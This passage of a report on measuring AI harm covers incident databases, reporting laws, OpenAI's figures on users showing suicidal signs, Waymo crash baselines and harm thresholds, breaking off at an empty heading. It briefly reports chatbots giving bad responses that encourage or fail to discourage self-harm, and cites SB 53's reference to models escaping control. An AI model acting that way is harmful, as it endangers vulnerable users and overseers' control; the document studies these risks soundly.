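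The Red Cross wound database had a similar weakness, because it covered only casualties who reached an ICRC hospital. Press reports are more likely to include deaths, but they leave out harm that is slow, subtle or spread thinly over many people. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalizes people from certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. No individual can afford to sue and no journalist takes an interest, so the lender may replace the model before anyone identifies the pattern.

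The ICRC's forms at least covered survivors as well as deaths, so the ICRC could calculate a mortality rate. A press database records cases of harm but not the people who used the same system safely.

Some harms are so private that no outsider can record them at the time. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) concerns a 29-year-old American woman who confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. Nobody can assess whether a chatbot contributed to such a death until someone finds the conversations.

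### Press-based incident databases

The two best-known public databases draw mainly on news reports but give very different totals. When Mengesha and colleagues compared them in 2026, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents. The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, held 9,218. The monitor also listed 5,312 hazards, meaning events that could plausibly have led to an incident.

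Much of the difference comes from how the two databases collect reports. The OECD's monitor gathers articles automatically and sorts them with language models. It groups articles that appear within four days of each other, so it can count a story that returns to the news months later as a second incident. It also picks up articles about trends that describe no particular event. The AI Incident Database relies on people to submit reports and on editors to check them. Its 123 named contributors supplied 84 per cent of submissions, so its coverage depends heavily on what a small group happens to read.

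The MIT AI Incident Tracker classifies the incidents in the AI Incident Database and scores their severity. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyses the version of 10 June 2026, which contained 1,498 incidents.

| Domain | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors | 567 | 38% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 314 | 21% |
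| Discrimination and toxicity | 243 | 16% |
| Misinformation | 196 | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 112 | 7% |
| Human-computer interaction | 42 | 3% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 24 | 2% |

These shares describe the incidents that people noticed and submitted. Malicious use may be the most common source of harm, or it may just be more newsworthy than a biased credit score. The small number of socioeconomic and environmental incidents is weak evidence that such harms are rare, because these harms seldom occur as a single event that a newspaper can report.

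The tracker scores each incident from 0 to 5 on ten dimensions of harm: physical, infrastructure, property, financial, environmental, malicious content, differential treatment, civil rights, democracy and privacy. Each dimension has separate scores for direct, indirect and inferred harm, which makes 30 scores per incident and 44,940 in all. Psychological harm is not one of the ten dimensions, so if a chatbot deepened someone's depression, a rater would have to enter this under another heading, such as physical harm, or leave it out.

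Researchers can use the scores to sort incidents. They can find every incident with a high score for physical harm and read the reports, or see that 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents scored 1 for direct financial harm and only 10 scored 5. But the scores only rank incidents, as Giudici and colleagues stress. A 4 is worse than a 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. Averaging is therefore misleading, because a 5 and a 1 have the same average as two 3s, even if the incident scored 5 was a disaster. Raters also disagree. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that curators of the AI Incident Database often gave the same incident different severity ratings because they had incomplete information.

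Giudici and colleagues combine the three kinds of score into an index of concentration, which measures how unevenly incidents are distributed across the severity levels, not how severe they are. The index would be 0.4619 if every incident had the same score for direct, indirect and inferred harm, whether that score was 1 or 5. Environmental harm ranks highest, at 0.4612, because almost every incident has the same low score for it. Malicious content ranks lowest, although its scores for direct harm lean further towards the severe end than those of any other category.

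The researchers warn that a high value does not by itself mean that harm is more severe, more frequent or affects more people. They still suggest that the categories with the highest values may deserve closer attention. This advice is hard to justify when the top category ranks first because many low scores add up. No index built from these scores could give a harm rate, because the tracker does not measure exposure.

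### Mandatory reports

A legal duty to report should produce a more complete count than the press does, at least for the harms the duty covers. The table compares the main duties in Europe and the United States.

| Duty | Who reports | What they report | When | Exposure included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (pending, like the other high-risk duties) | Providers of high-risk systems, with a supporting duty on deployers | Deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | Within 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure | No |
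| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | No |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of the most powerful models | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No |
| US order on automated-vehicle crashes, first issued in 2021 | Manufacturers and operators named by the regulator | Crashes with the system in use in the last 30 seconds and a serious outcome, such as a death, an airbag deployment or an injured pedestrian | Since June 2025, within 5 days for the most serious and monthly for others | No |
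| US medical-device reports | Manufacturers, importers and hospitals | Deaths and serious injuries; manufacturers also report dangerous malfunctions | Manufacturers within 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed; hospitals within 10 working days | No |

New York's RAISE Act will add a duty much like California's in 2027. Mengesha and colleagues found that, as of May 2026, no other jurisdiction had a general requirement to report AI incidents. They also object that the EU's definition of a serious incident excludes many that most people would call serious, and that reports go to separate authorities with no mandate to combine or publish them.

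The reporting duties don't cover much of the harm that ordinary chatbots may do. SB 53 deals with catastrophes and dangerous failures of control, so it would normally not cover one user's suicide after months of conversation. Medical-device reporting covers only products that count as medical devices. By May 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration had not approved any AI chatbot to diagnose or treat a mental disorder, but people were already asking general-purpose chatbots for that kind of help.

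None of the duties requires the person reporting an incident to state how much people used the system. The crash order produces the best counts of the five, although two companies may report the same crash. But to work out how far automated vehicles had driven, Mengesha and colleagues had to combine a trade association's estimates with mileage milestones that the robotaxi company Waymo had posted online. They estimated that Waymo's cars had covered about 170 million miles by the end of 2025. Waymo's share of the industry's total was either 49 or 68 per cent, depending on the source, so the total was either 347 or 250 million miles, and any comparison of crash rates is uncertain as a result.

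A duty to report also affects which events people report. Mengesha and colleagues examined data on cyberattacks from the telecoms company Verizon, which compiles cases from investigators, insurers and police. Among large financial firms, 87 per cent of the recorded incidents in one year were confirmed data breaches, and 96 per cent in the next. This is probably because these firms must disclose breaches, so they investigate them thoroughly and deal with lesser incidents privately. Recorded breaches at large firms fell from 117 to 50 between the two years, while those in the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Verizon's contributors change from year to year, so the fall at large firms was probably due to a change in who sent in data rather than to fewer attacks.

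EU medical-device law offers a better model for measuring exposure to AI systems. Under Article 86 of the Medical Device Regulation, makers of all but the lowest-risk devices must write periodic safety reports that include sales volumes and an estimate of the number of people using the device. AI regulators could ask providers for similar figures, such as monthly users or conversations by type of use. This would be a modest burden for companies that already collect them.

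### Company telemetry

Telemetry is the data that a company automatically collects on how people use its product. It is the only source that can record private conversations as they happen, and it can supply both the cases and the exposure. But the company chooses the definitions and decides what to publish, and outsiders usually cannot check the results.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on 27 October of that year, gave estimates for three kinds of distress or dependence.

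| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs, including suicidal thoughts) |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

To produce such estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what these conversations look like, consulted clinicians on the definitions and used a detection system to look for matches in real use. The categories overlap, so the percentages cannot be added together. The company called the numbers an initial analysis that might change substantially, because small differences in method have a large effect on measurements of rare events.

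Suppose, in an invented example, that 1,500 of every million users actually show explicit signs of suicidal planning. A detector that catches 80 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else will flag about 2,200 people, about 1,000 of them wrongly. If it wrongly flags 0.2 per cent instead, it will flag about 3,200 people, and the apparent share of users at risk will rise from 0.22 to 0.32 per cent, although nothing about the users has changed. A stricter detector would raise fewer false alarms but miss more people in danger. OpenAI acknowledged this trade-off and accepted some false alarms to avoid missing too many cases.

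The figures also measure distress, not harm done by ChatGPT. Many of these people would have been in distress without it, and some may have got help because of it. For a harm rate, the figures are best treated as an estimate of exposure, meaning how many vulnerable people are talking to the system when a bad answer could hurt them.

OpenAI gave no new prevalence figures in *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026), but it reported more than 900 million weekly users. If the October rates still held, about 1.35 million people a week showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 630,000 showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI had warned that its later measurements might not be comparable with the first ones, so a new figure would not necessarily reveal a trend.

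In October 2026 OpenAI released its first report on teenage users. They spent an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and fewer than 2 per cent used it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). These figures measure exposure, and the average reveals little about the heaviest users, who may be most at risk. OpenAI also reported that nearly half of the teenagers shown a reminder to take a break paused or stopped within five minutes. Judging whether the reminders work would require knowing how many would have done so anyway.

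Outside testers have questioned how reliably OpenAI responds to danger signs. Researchers at the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the campaign group Common Sense Media, discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, as described in the institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. No parent account received an alert. OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to activate after accounts are linked, so most of the tests may have finished too early. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news article that draws on Reuters, Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough. The tests are a serious warning for parents but weaker evidence about OpenAI's statistics, because a system can detect a conversation and still fail to send an alert.

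Human review cannot easily make up for errors in automated detection. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of staff who go through millions of messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones. Reviewers would not need to keep up with them all to produce statistics, because they could estimate how many cases the detector misses by reading a random sample of conversations, including ones it did not flag.

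### Surveys, health records and court records

Surveys can reach people who would never report a harm to a company or a newspaper. They work best for common harms. If a harm affects one user in 10,000, a survey of 2,000 users will probably find no cases. Surveys also depend on respondents' memory and candour, and they cannot include anyone who has died.

The wording of a survey can matter as much as its size. Mengesha and colleagues cite a December 2025 survey in which 32 per cent of American adults had used a chatbot for health information. In another, from October 2025, 35 per cent of those aged 18 to 49 used AI tools for mental health support at least once a week. Weekly use for mental health is unlikely to be more common than any use for health. The second survey's younger respondents may explain part of the gap, but the two surveys probably also measured different things.

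Health records are better evidence of injury than news reports, because hospitals record overdoses and coroners record suicides whether or not a journalist takes an interest. But neither has a routine reason to ask about chatbots, so the records may not mention an AI system that was involved. Adding a standard question about chatbot use would help, provided staff asked it of every patient with a similar injury. If they asked only when a relative raised the subject, the answers would mostly reflect what relatives already suspected.

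Court records can contain what the other sources lack, including full conversations and a company's internal documents. But they cover very few cases, because someone has to discover the conversations, find a lawyer and identify a defendant worth suing. In its February 2026 update, OpenAI reported that a court had grouped a number of mental-health cases about ChatGPT in one California proceeding, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more. A rise in lawsuits after such a step may reflect the work of law firms rather than a rise in harm. The complaints also contain allegations that no court has yet tested.

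### Measures taken far from the harm

Because data on actual harm are poor, many researchers measure the system instead. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 791 measures of AI ethics from 257 papers, covering principles such as fairness, privacy and transparency. About 57 per cent of the measures assessed the model itself, 43 per cent its output, and only 25 per cent how people interacted with that output. A measure could count in more than one group.

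The reviewers found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one component to harm that users later experienced. A typical measure is the share of a model's sentence completions that contain offensive language. It indicates what the model tends to write, but not who read it or how it affected them. Rismani and colleagues call this a measure of hazard, a condition that could lead to harm. In the terms used for weapons, it is evidence of a foreseeable effect, and someone still has to link it to an observed effect.

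Only 27 per cent of the measures came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, and few of the papers that gave one discussed where to set the limit. None of the papers explained how its measures could support long-term monitoring. The reviewers finished collecting papers in February 2024 and concentrated on systems built for particular applications, so the findings may not hold for more recent work on chatbots.

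The research group Transluce published a much more realistic test in August 2026. It simulated over 50,000 conversations between people in a mental health crisis and 77 variants of AI models, drawing on anonymized information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how real users seek mental health support. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis but still sometimes responded poorly in less clear-cut situations, such as role-play about suicide. Simulation avoids under-reporting because the testers have every conversation. But simulated users can't be hurt, so the results show how often models respond badly without showing how often those responses harm people.

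### Comparing harm between two periods

Mengesha and colleagues designed their framework for analysts who must work with such incomplete sources. The analyst estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, compares how fast each has grown, and assigns the result to one of four categories.

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per unit of exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
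| Harm per unit of exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

Every estimate gets a confidence rating. Direct measurements from an authoritative source, such as official crash reports, rank highest. Estimates pieced together from partial sources rank second, and ranges supplied by experts rank third. If the experts cannot agree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst gives no estimate. The overall result is only as reliable as the weaker of its two parts, so excellent crash data combined with a rough mileage estimate earns a medium rating.

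The researchers' main case study covers conversations in which American users seek a chatbot's support with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A conversation counts as a case if the chatbot encourages such thoughts or behaviour, or fails to discourage them. Incident databases were of little help. The AI Incident Database had 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the 2025 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Nearly all of these cases came from two entries about general patterns, one of which reported a statement by OpenAI about suicidal users. The OECD's monitor had 77 matches for 2025, but only three separate events remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles.

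The researchers therefore relied on company data. They estimated the number of Americans using chatbots each week, assumed that 0.15 per cent of them had a relevant conversation, the share OpenAI had found for ChatGPT, and multiplied the result by the share of bad responses in OpenAI's tests.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | About 3 times |
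| Conversations with a bad response (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | About 1.7 times |
| Bad responses as a share of conversations | 60% | 33% | Down by almost half |

Total harm rose while harm per conversation fell, so the researchers classified the trend as mitigating, with medium confidence. They also simulated how errors in the estimates might affect the result, assuming that each harm figure could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and each exposure figure by a factor of 1.5. The simulation gave a probability of 59 per cent for mitigating, 10 per cent for escalating and 32 per cent for unclassifiable.

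The direction of the trend is plausible, since OpenAI and Transluce both found that newer models respond better. The totals of 2.4 and 4 million are much less reliable. The shares of bad responses come from conversations OpenAI chose for their difficulty, and the company warned that error rates in such tests do not represent ordinary use. Applying them to every conversation about suicide probably exaggerates the number of bad responses, perhaps greatly. OpenAI also counted any response that did not fully meet its guidelines, which is a stricter standard than the case definition. Neither the totals nor Transluce's simulations show how often a bad response harms someone.

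The researchers used 0.15 per cent throughout their estimate of exposure, so they assumed that the share of users seeking this kind of help was the same in January 2024 as in late 2025, and the same for every chatbot. If people became more willing to confide in chatbots over those two years, exposure grew by more than they estimated. The researchers also point out that the figures do not separate teenagers from adults, although most of the best-known deaths involve teenagers.

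The method works less well for deliberate harm, which is the largest domain in the MIT tracker. Attackers do not disclose their attempts, and failed ones usually go unreported, so there is no good measure of exposure. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend for either deepfake scams or AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms.

For harms that are too private or diffuse for incident reports, they conclude that analysts need population surveys and data from providers. The self-harm study shows that the most helpful figure would be the rate of bad responses in real use. OpenAI reported that bad responses about suicide and self-harm had fallen by an estimated 65 per cent in real use, but it did not publish the rate itself. With that rate, Mengesha and colleagues could have avoided relying on results from unusually difficult tests.

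## Baselines and thresholds for too much harm

A regulator who knew exactly how often a chatbot gave dangerous answers would still have to decide whether that was too often. Measurement can supply most of the baseline, but setting the threshold also requires judging how much harm people should have to accept.

### Three baselines

An analyst can compare a system with what would happen without it, with the practice it replaces, or with the best available alternative. These comparisons can give opposite results. In the invented figures below, 12 in every 100,000 questions to the pharmacy's dosing chatbot end with a child needing treatment.

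| Baseline | What parents do instead | Children needing treatment per 100,000 | Result for the chatbot, at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No system | Guess the dose | 30 | Passes |
| Practice replaced | Read the leaflet | 15 | Passes |
| Best available alternative | Ring a pharmacist | 4 | Fails |

Which row is the right one to use depends partly on facts about the users. If the pharmacy closed its telephone line when it launched the chatbot, then the pharmacist is the practice that the chatbot replaced, and the chatbot fails that comparison too. If most parents ask at three in the morning, when no pharmacist is on duty, the figure of 4 is for a service they could not have used.

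In the debate over weapons, the Red Cross used existing practice as its baseline, while the International Court of Justice's test compares a weapon with the least harmful alternative.

### Driverless cars and the average driver

Driverless taxis are the best-measured AI systems, because American states record human drivers' crashes and a federal order requires operators to report the taxis' crashes. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, also publishes the mileage needed to turn its crashes into rates. The most recent peer-reviewed comparison that Waymo lists is by its own researchers, Kusano and colleagues, in *Traffic Injury Prevention* (2025). They found that over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, Waymo's taxis had 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The largest reduction was at intersections, where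 the taxis had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes.

Waymo has since applied the same method to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

The human benchmark covers passenger vehicles in the areas where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Waymo's analysts give more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most, since dense parts of a city have more crashes. For injuries of any severity, they also raise the human figure because 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. They don't make this correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments. They also can't adjust for time of day because they lack the mileage data.

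The rates being compared also need to count the same thing. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, while Americans drove 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. An operator counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. A fleet with a rate of 2.5 would be safer than average, but an analyst who compared it with 1.9 would conclude that it was more dangerous.

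*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund, examined crashes between July 2021 and December 2024. Operators of self-driving cars then had to report even slight scrapes, which human drivers seldom report. The researchers therefore read the accounts of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, of which 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 of these crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas, a rate 68 per cent lower (95 per cent interval, 60 to 75 per cent).

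Both comparisons favour Waymo, but they use very different baselines. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from geography, because Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area, while Waymo gave more weight to the busy districts its taxis serve. Waymo's own rate in San Francisco is 0.67, which is 90 per cent below its benchmark but only 47 per cent below Teoh and colleagues' figure. Weighting by district is fairer, since a taxi in the city centre meets more hazards than a car in a suburb, but a reader who sees only the 90 per cent figure cannot tell how much of it depends on that weighting.

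Injury figures are hard to compare because a human-driven car always has someone inside, while 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had no one aboard. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimated the effect using crashes from all the operators that report to the government. Someone was hurt in 66 per cent of the human drivers' crashes and 28 per cent of the driverless ones. When the driverless car had a passenger, the share rose to 44 per cent, so occupancy accounts for about 42 per cent of the gap. These are shares of crashes, not rates per mile. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that the reduction in its airbag crashes is about as large as the reduction in its injury crashes. This is good evidence that empty cars do not explain the whole result. Teoh and colleagues add that having fewer people at risk benefits the public, unless robotaxis also add to traffic.

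Analysts must also decide how severe a crash has to be before they count it. Jang first counted crashes in which someone was clearly injured, an airbag deployed or any vehicle needed a tow. By this definition, the share of crashes that involved reversing was 10.3 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. But operators tow a driverless car whenever its software cannot resume driving, even if the damage is slight. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crashes remained in the driverless group.

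### Which drivers a robotaxi replaces

Other objections concern the use of the average driver as the baseline. Teoh and colleagues point out that the average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so it doesn't show how well people could drive. Nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. Insurance claims allow a partial test of a stricter baseline, which made little difference in Waymo's figures. Waymo reports that over 25 million miles, its taxis had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than people driving cars built between 2018 and 2021.

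In July 2026 the New York campaign group Open Plans and researchers at Hunter College proposed another baseline, the professional drivers whom robotaxis would replace. According to Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion*, these drivers were 14 times safer than the city's average driver. Waymo's taxis had passed easily against the average driver, but they seemed to fail against the professionals on the most serious outcome. Per mile, they had 67 per cent fewer injury crashes than the professionals but 1.5 times as many crashes that killed or seriously injured someone.

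The evidence for that failure was very thin. *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (Nessen, 2026) reported that the researchers had counted 16 such crashes for New York's drivers and three for Waymo across the whole country. A count of three is compatible with a long-run average from 0.6 to 8.8. The true ratio, estimated at 1.5, could therefore have been anywhere from 0.3 to 4.4, even if the New York figure were exact.

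Miller (2026), in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*, objected to counting one of the three crashes. An empty Waymo was waiting at a red light in San Francisco when a Tesla travelling at 98 miles per hour hit the line of cars, killing a person in another car, which then bumped the Waymo. Excluding this crash would reduce the ratio to 1, but an analyst who did so would also have to exclude crashes that were not the professional drivers' fault.

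The researchers later retracted their safety analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data on for-hire vehicles, but this does not affect their argument about the baseline. Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* calls Waymo's early record "encouraging" but recommends that operators compare themselves with professional drivers before they can get a licence. Waymo answers that no public source reports both crashes and mileage for such drivers across a wide range of outcomes. That is a reason for cities to collect the data. They would also need to compare drivers in the same place, since Waymo's benchmark rate of injury crashes for human drivers is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix.

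Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, adds a comparison with the best alternative, arguing that there are better ways to prevent fatal crashes even if robotaxis prove safer. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* disputes his doubt about safety and puts Waymo's rate of serious injuries at about a tenth of the human rate. The Argument has the better case on serious injuries. Waymo's figures imply about three serious-injury crashes, compared with the 58 its benchmark predicts, and even the upper limit of 8.8 would be 85 per cent fewer. Zipper's doubt about whether robotaxis are safer is still justified for deaths alone.

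### The statistics of rare harm

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 0.022 per million miles. At that rate, 50 million miles would produce 1.1 fatal crashes on average, and a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have none about one time in three.

A record with no harmful events still puts an upper bound on the rate of harm. If harm occurs at a rate *p* per unit of exposure, the chance of seeing none in *n* units is about *e*^(−*np*). Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives *np* = 3.0, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is about 3/*n*. For 50 million miles without a fatal crash, the bound is 0.06 fatal crashes per million miles, nearly three times the human rate.

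Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the rule in *Driving to Safety* (2016), when driverless cars had covered very little distance. American drivers then caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that it was no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by that rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If a fleet really were 20 per cent safer, a study would need about 11 billion miles of driving to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

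Waymo has driven almost 275 million miles, and its record includes the fatal San Francisco crash, although its car was stationary. The company says it still has too few miles to test for a difference in fatal crashes. CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles* (2025) made the same point when the total was 96 million, a distance over which chance could easily produce no deaths or several.

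Detecting a small increase in a rare harm is harder still. Suppose 10 in every 100,000 people die of some cause each year, which is close to the world's suicide rate, and a product raises this by 10 per cent among its users. A researcher compares users with similar non-users, and wants an 80 per cent chance of finding the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The number of person-years needed in each group is

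*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*r*₁ + *r*₂) / (*r*₂ − *r*₁)²

where *r*₁ is the baseline rate and *r*₂ the raised one. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. With rates of 0.00010 and 0.00011, *n* is about 16.5 million. The researcher would expect about 1,650 deaths among the non-users and 1,810 among the users.

| Rise over a baseline of 10 deaths per 100,000 | Person-years needed in each group |
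|---|---|
| 10% | 16.5 million |
| 50% | 785,000 |
| 100% | 235,000 |

If national statistics gave the baseline exactly, detecting the 10 per cent rise would require about 8 million person-years of users and no second group. With only a million people in each group for a year, the expected numbers of deaths would be 100 and 110, and the study would miss the difference about nine times in ten. "No significant difference" in a study of that size is therefore very weak evidence of safety. Yet among 100 million users, the same increase would mean 1,000 extra deaths a year.

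The largest chatbots have enough users to study, far more than 16 million, but a researcher would have to link them to death records and find non-users who were otherwise alike. Finding a close enough match is difficult when the effect is small, because a slight difference in age or prior illness between the groups could also produce a gap of 10 per cent.

### From a baseline to a limit

A regulator with a perfect baseline would still have to decide how much harm to allow. Waymo states that its comparison with human drivers is not meant to establish what level of safety is reasonable, and Teoh and colleagues deny that a lower crash rate than humans makes a driverless service "safe". The limit is *B* × (1 + *m*), where *B* is the baseline and *m* is the excess the regulator will tolerate, as a fraction of *B*. Researchers can estimate *B*, but the regulator has to choose *m*. It could be zero,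 0.1 for a product people badly need, or even negative. A regulator who wanted robotaxis to be at least twice as safe as human drivers would set *m* at −0.5.

A test of statistical significance can show that an excess of deaths is probably real, but whether the excess is large enough to matter is a separate decision. Suppose the regulator set *m* at the smallest excess that would be significant. Where the baseline predicts 100 deaths, *m* would be about 20 per cent, and where it predicts 10,000, about 2 per cent. The limit would tighten as a product became popular, even if each user's risk stayed the same, and a company with few users could do much more harm per user before the regulator intervened.

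Many thresholds rest partly on data and partly on choice, as the Red Cross's mortality limits did. When Mengesha and colleagues classify trends in AI harm, they treat changes of less than about 5 per cent as no change, which is a working convention. A threshold can be useful without a derivation, as long as the people who set it admit that they chose it and others know what it counts. The table compares three thresholds that governments or international agencies have used.

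| Threshold | What people count | Baseline | Limit | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-fifths rule, 1978 | Share of applicants selected | The group with the highest rate | Below 80% of that rate | Evidence of discrimination, which the employer can answer |
| Famine classification | Hunger, child malnutrition and deaths | None in the definition | Fixed rates for all three | None in law |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Deaths, serious injuries and property damage | None | More than 50 people or $1 billion in one incident | Developers must assess and manage the risk |

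### The four-fifths rule

In 1978 four American federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under their best-known provision, enforcement agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate. The recruitment tool imagined earlier invites 30 per cent of men and 15 per cent of equally qualified women to interview, so women's selection rate is half that of men, below the four-fifths threshold.

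Unlike the baseline, which is measured, the four-fifths threshold is a compromise. The consultant Dan Biddle, in his book *Adverse Impact and Test Validation*, traces it to a California committee of the early 1970s, where some members wanted 70 per cent and others 90.

A fixed ratio is unreliable for small samples. Suppose a firm hires 10 of 20 men and 3 of 10 women. The rates are 50 and 30 per cent, so the ratio is 60 per cent and the firm fails an 80 per cent threshold. If it had hired one more woman, the ratio would have been exactly 80 per cent and it would have passed. If the firm had chosen its 13 recruits at random, three or fewer would have been women about 26 per cent of the time, so the result is hardly evidence of bias.

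With large samples, the ratio can instead miss a real difference. Suppose an AI system screens 10,000 men and 10,000 women, and accepts 50 per cent of the men and 42 per cent of the women. The ratio is 84 per cent, which meets the threshold, although 800 fewer women are accepted and chance could not plausibly explain the difference. The ratio also depends on which outcome the analyst counts. If 95 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of another pass a test, the ratio of pass rates is 84 per cent, but members of the second group fail four times as often.

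Under the Guidelines, a difference too small to fail the four-fifths rule can still count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers. The rule works best as a quick screen for where to investigate, followed by a significance test. New York City's law on automated hiring tools, which the city began enforcing in 2023, requires employers to publish the ratios from a yearly audit but sets no minimum ratio.

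The strongest current objection to the Guidelines is constitutional. In an opinion of 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that they "embrace an unconstitutional reading" of federal employment law. The following month OPM, the government's personnel office, removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations because, it said, they encourage employers to consider race. A fixed ratio strengthens that incentive, because an employer at 78 per cent can see exactly how many more people from one group it must select to reach 80. The employer could instead rely on the business-necessity defence.

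The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the employment statute, planned to rescind its own part of the Guidelines. The National Law Review reported that the final rule was projected for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. It also reported the commission's statement that other agencies could keep applying the Guidelines. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) advises employers to keep checking for disparities, because their liability does not depend on the Guidelines. If the limit is rescinded, courts will still have to decide how large a disparity is too large, but without an official number to start from.

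### California's catastrophe figures

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that one of the most powerful AI models will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped its developer's or user's control, or carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it.

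Large developers must publish a plan for assessing and reducing such risks, and the state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. The figures therefore mostly determine what a company has to plan for, and they do not set a number of deaths at which the state must withdraw a model. Some reporting duties apply well below these figures, since a developer must report a loss of control that injures even one person.

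The legislature did not derive the numbers from a baseline. The bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024 set the equivalent threshold at "mass casualties" or $500 million in damage. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislators passed in June 2025 used 100 deaths or serious injuries. A disaster with 100 victims is not different in kind from one with 50, so these differences reflect political judgement and bargaining.

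A more serious criticism is that the definition covers only harm from a "single incident". It includes an attack that kills 51 people but excludes 5,000 suicides after separate conversations, even if the same fault in a model contributed to all of them. The figures also are not adjusted for exposure, though this is reasonable for a disaster that could kill people who never used the model.

The law's defenders can reply that it deals with disasters too large to correct afterwards, and that other laws cover ordinary injuries. With a fixed number, companies also know clearly which risks they must plan for. These are good reasons to have a separate rule for catastrophes, but they do not justify treating the 50-death figure as a general measure of how much harm from AI is acceptable.

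### The famine thresholds

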